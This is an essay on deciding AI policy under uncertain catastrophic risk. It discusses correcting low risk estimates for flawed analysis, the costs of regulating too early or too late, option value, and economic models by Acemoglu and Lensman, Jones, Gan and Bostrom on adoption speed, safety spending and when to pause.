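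A forecasting track record is almost impossible to build for rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters whose real chance is 0.1%. There is a 95% chance that none of them happens, so the forecaster will usually look accurate despite overstating every risk tenfold. Good forecasts of elections and economic statistics would hide the error, because a mistake of less than one percentage point barely affects the average score.

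The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid estimating. It either takes a precaution or doesn't, and each choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. In the earlier case, a $1 billion precaution would prevent half of a $100 billion harm, so the break-even probability was 2%. A government that judges the precaution purely on cost and turns it down is acting as if the chance of harm is below 2%, even if no official writes that down. Leaving the estimate unwritten may not make it any better, and it makes the estimate much harder to criticise.

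In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander questions its claim that some restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk. He asks how anyone can say so confidently if forecasts in this area are unreliable. He concludes only that the uncertainty counts against confident claims on both sides, not that governments should restrict AI.

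This reply works against anyone who treats the lack of a reliable estimate as a reason to assume that the risk is negligible. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and still help if the risk turns out to be negligible. The unstated estimate can also be hard to identify. If an official rejects a precaution because it seems unlikely to work or might itself cause harm, the decision is little evidence of how likely the official thinks a disaster is.

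The dispute matters less in many real decisions than it does in theory. Estimates of 1% and 6% lead to opposite choices when the break-even probability is 2%, but to the same choice when it is 0.2%. Officials can use rough numbers to tell which case they face. If the choice changes within the range of estimates that informed people defend, officials need the methods for choosing without agreed probabilities. Averaging the estimates would only hide the fact that the choice depends on which one is used.

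### Correcting for a flawed analysis

Unreliability can also go into the calculation itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the problem that Bostrom raised, that the analysis behind a very low estimate may be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the analysis. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

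The corrected risk combines the risk if the analysis is right with the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The corrected risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

The correction matters much less when the original estimate is higher. The table keeps both of the other inputs at 1 in 1,000.

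| Published estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the experts' reasoning is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions from medical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

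Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds: the theory may not suit the problem, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. In predicting an asteroid's path, the theory is the law of gravity, the model includes the choice of which planets to count, and the calculation is the arithmetic. An analysis that has a 99% chance of being right at each stage has about a 97% chance of being right overall. The calculation is the easiest part to check, but it can still go badly wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

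*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat dangerous experiments, reports an extreme example, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher than that. A judge assessing whether an experiment is safe therefore learns little from such an estimate and should ask how carefully other people have checked the argument behind it.

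Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for risks in general, a flawed analysis could overstate the danger as easily as understate it. But when the published figure is one in a billion, the true probability can hardly be lower, so nearly any doubt about the analysis raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates close to 100%, which counts against the premise of Cappelen and colleagues that an AI safety failure is certain. If their argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of failure in that case were 20%, the overall probability of failure would fall to 92%.

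For AI, the correction mostly affects people who dismiss the danger with a very small number. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% but admits a 10% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.11%, about eleven times their original figure. The Delphi survey's 14% could move either way. If there is an even chance that the panel's judgement is badly wrong, the estimate falls to 7.5% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 22% if it is 30%.

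The hardest input to defend is the risk that remains if the analysis is wrong. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing that input from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 makes the total a hundred times higher, and the analysis can't help anyone choose between the two values because the input assumes it is wrong. Ord and colleagues say that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but that crude ones are enough to change how people look at a calculation. They are right about a claimed risk of one in a billion, but crude values don't provide a usable probability for AI, where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to guesswork applies to the correction as well.

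A second argument can reduce the doubt if it fails independently of the first. The 272 people in the Delphi survey provide far fewer than 272 independent checks, because they read one another's reasons between rounds and many probably knew the same research beforehand. Adding another hundred similar experts would narrow the published range but do little to correct a mistake they all share. Governments would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the laboratory trial with novices, which led forecasters to lower their estimate of the risk of a deadly outbreak.

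## What acting too early costs compared with acting too late

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can make two mistakes. It can restrict systems that would have been safe, or permit systems that go on to cause serious harm. Let A be what society loses through the first mistake, and B the extra harm it suffers through the second. If p is the chance that the systems are dangerous, restriction costs less on average when

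(1 − p) × A < p × B

which simplifies to p > A / (A + B). If A is $50 billion and B is $450 billion, restriction is the better choice when the chance of danger is above 10%. Doubling A to $100 billion raises the bar to about 18%. This is close to the earlier break-even probability, except that A covers everything society gives up if the danger turns out not to exist.

### What each mistake costs

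Acting too early most obviously deprives people of AI's benefits. ITIF lists better access for people with disabilities, personalized education and healthcare, and economic growth. It calls the potential economic cost of premature regulation "massive" but gives no figure. The losses could be large. If AI would lead to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delays the drug by three years would result in 300,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented.

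Officials may fear acting too late more than they should, because the victims of a disaster can be named, while nobody can tell which patients would have lived if regulation had not delayed a treatment. Nuclear power is the standard example of harm from regulation that is hard to see. Critics argue that increasingly strict safety rules made reactors so expensive that countries burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Others blame the expense mainly on badly managed construction and on companies changing the design from plant to plant. If they are right, looser rules would have saved far fewer lives than the critics claim.

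Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Exempting small developers avoids much of this problem. The burden also grows if each state requires a different report, and Bommasani and colleagues consider it critical for states to work towards making their rules match.

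Acting too late allows harm that the rules would have prevented, and it can make later action harder because companies and hospitals that have built their work around a system will lose more if a regulator withdraws it. Acting too early or too late can also concentrate power. A strict licensing law lets officials choose who may build advanced AI, while a long period without rules may leave one company strong enough to resist later rules.

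### Keeping a choice open

How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the consequences in 1974. For example, people can't restore a wild valley once they have built on it. If better information is on its way, preserving the valley has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can still decide whether to build after the information arrives.

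Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it for anyone to copy would gain society $20 billion if it is safe and lose $100 billion if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would give up $2 billion of the gains. The table shows the average result in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release is permanent, and tests will settle whether the model is safe | 8 | 16.2 |
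| Release is permanent, and tests will reveal nothing | 8 | 6.2 |
| The developer can withdraw a dangerous model after $5 billion of harm, and tests will settle the question | 17.5 | 16.2 |

Waiting is better only in the first row. If a delay brings no new information, it postpones the benefits and leaves the risk unchanged. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it is a way to find out whether it is dangerous while limiting the harm.

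The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation, because laws can be hard to reverse too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices can shape a technology for a long time. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion a year and take 20 years to repeal, and that evidence due next year has an 80% chance of showing the law is unnecessary. Passing it now would waste an average of $16 billion. Suppose also that, if the danger is real, a year without the law would cost $10 billion more than a year with it. Waiting for the evidence would then cost an average of $2 billion. A law that expires after one year unless legislators renew it would waste an average of only $0.8 billion.

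A temporary law is therefore better than both alternatives in this example, but only if legislators can renew it when they should. The kind of deadlock that has held up a data privacy law in Congress could also let a safety law lapse, no matter how strong the evidence for it had become.

Companies have their own reasons to delay deploying AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a small trial or wait. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and trials more valuable. Faster expected progress can also make immediate deployment less attractive, if a system installed today will benefit little from later improvements. A rule that delays deployment therefore costs less than it seems to when many firms would have waited anyway.

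### Slow adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry in its model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, it harms every industry using it, in proportion to how capable it has become, and some industries cannot switch back.

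The longer we go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is still coming. In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, the average wait is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

An industry should switch once its extra output is worth more than the loss it risks. At the start, the yearly chance of getting stuck with a disastrous technology is

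20% × 5% × 50% = 0.5%

The three probabilities are the chance that a disaster is coming, the chance that it strikes this year if it is coming, and the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The damage is also severe, at one to five times the industry's output for as long as the industry stays stuck. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the whole economy should take about 40 years to switch. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the switch should take almost 60 years.

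In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. Faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. And when benefits are growing quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. This result depends on the damage exceeding what the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, they find that faster improvement should speed up adoption.

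The next table applies their formula to the published example and to two variations.

| Inputs | First industries switch | All have switched |
|---|---|---|
| Published example, with 2.6% improvement | After about 18 years | After about 43 years |
| Published example, with 3.8% improvement | After about 9 years | After about 59 years |
| 2.6%, but the new technology starts out twice as good as the old one | At once | After about 23 years |
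| 2.6%, but the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 20% | After about 4 years | After about 14 years |

The published example starts with two equally good technologies, so waiting sacrifices almost no benefit at first. If the new technology started out twice as good, the delay would be about 20 years shorter. The chance of disaster matters even more. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator holds back AI after dramatically overestimating a catastrophe. On the example's figures, a regulator who believed the chance was 20% when it was really 2% would delay full adoption by almost 30 years.

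Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. Narayanan and Kapoor would object mainly to this assumption about learning, since they expect people to discover most problems by deploying AI in minor roles. If they are right, a slow start also delays the evidence that would justify going faster.

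Despite these doubts, there is still a case for some regulation. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt a dangerous technology too early, and the industries that adopt first may be the ones where it does most harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal policy is to tax each industry according to the harm its companies ignore. If regulators don't know enough to do that, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough, and let the others choose whether to adopt it. Most people would then get the benefits early, if regulators can tell which industries are dangerous.

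In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use reveals the technology's effects but may spread a danger that nobody can reverse, while waiting is safer but delays the gains. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. A company that chooses to go slower than the limit does so because it might learn something useful, and society also gains from its caution.

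Regulators would also have no reason to abandon the limit later, which matters because companies will lobby to change it. But the proof assumes the regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and stop a company at the limit. A national regulator can do neither for a model that foreign developers have released for anyone to copy.

### Growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a yearly risk of extinction. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is then worthwhile if

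yearly risk × 6 < 10%

A 1% risk passes because 6% is less than 10%. A 2% risk fails, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the model works.

With the 1% risk, people should stop using the AI once they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and plays the same role as η in Weitzman's model. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

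Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. AI can also halve the death rate in this model, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

| Value of γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
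| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of death of only about 7%. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, because the added years offset the risk of death. People who disagree about whether to accept AI's risks may therefore disagree about how much AI will improve medicine. Jones's figures support considerable caution if AI mostly makes people richer, but they support taking large risks if it doubles lifespans.

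The answer also depends on who decides. People with little money gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to accept the risk. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But everyone would face the extinction risk those entrepreneurs chose.

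The main limitation of both models is that they compare using AI with never using it. Most proposals would only delay AI, and Jones notes that delay may be best while people can still reduce the risk. As a rough estimate from his assumptions, cutting the death rate by half a percentage point would save 40 million of the world's eight billion people each year. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than were lost by waiting if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. That threshold is much lower than the table suggests, although the estimate counts only people alive today and assumes that the medical benefits would arrive at once.

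### Paying for safety without waiting

Governments could also let AI develop at full speed and spend heavily on making it safer. If AI turned out to be harmless, they would have wasted the money but not delayed the benefits. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares this choice with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

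US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US output per person of $85,000. The right amount to spend is smaller because spending can't remove all of the risk. In his central case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that people could eliminate half of it, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

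| Change to the central case | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People can eliminate only a fifth of the total risk | 5.9% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, or about $850 per American each year. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. As with the futures in RAND's water study, these shares are not probabilities.

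The least certain input is how much the spending would reduce the risk. The figure for the value of a life comes from decades of government practice, and experts have at least offered estimates of the risk, but there is no record of how a given amount of spending affects the chance of extinction. Jones makes a strong case for spending enough to find out whether it reduces the risk, but a weaker one for committing 15.8% of output before anyone knows.

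### When a pause is worth most

Models published in 2026 differ on when to slow down. In Gan's model of a company that learns about safety as it develops AI, a pause helps most at the beginning. The risk of losing control in that scenario is 75%. A one-month pause at the start would cut it to about 72%, or to about 68% if the company moved its research computers to safety work. The later the pause starts, the less it helps, and after about 16 months it has no benefit. By then the company's existing AI system is dangerous to keep running, and most of the risk that new knowledge could have prevented has passed.

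On Jones's medical assumptions, a month's delay does more good than harm if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Gan's early one-month pause would cut the risk by much more than that if losing control of AI meant extinction. Even if the starting risk were 1% and the pause removed the same share of it, the risk would fall by about 0.08 points. But the pause would do more harm than good if research made AI safer much more slowly than Gan assumed.

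Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead finds that for many of the inputs he tries, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Gan's model can give a similar result if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, because researchers would then learn more during a later pause. The practical weakness of a late pause is that a company must stop when its product is most valuable and its competitors are closest. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop for days or weeks, but not that they would stop for longer under those conditions.

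Bostrom also finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will eventually die without a medical breakthrough. If people have an average of 40 years left and successful AI would give them 400, developing it would raise their average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of it killing them was below 90%.

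This seems to contradict his earlier estimate that a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth 100 million lives because that estimate counted future people, while the new one includes only people who already exist. In a note to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake, and that a full judgement would have to consider other factors too. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, which patients normally give before an operation but which nobody has sought from the eight billion people superintelligence would affect.

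A country that slows down alone may also lose ground to a rival that doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, with the chance of catastrophe set at 15%. A pause is in a state's interest when the possible harm from a catastrophe outweighs what the state expects to gain from the race. When the two states are nearly level, the most common result is that both prefer to pause, presumably because neither can count on winning. The risk of falling behind is then a weaker reason to keep racing than it appears. But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and one that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may keep racing even when a pause would serve it better.
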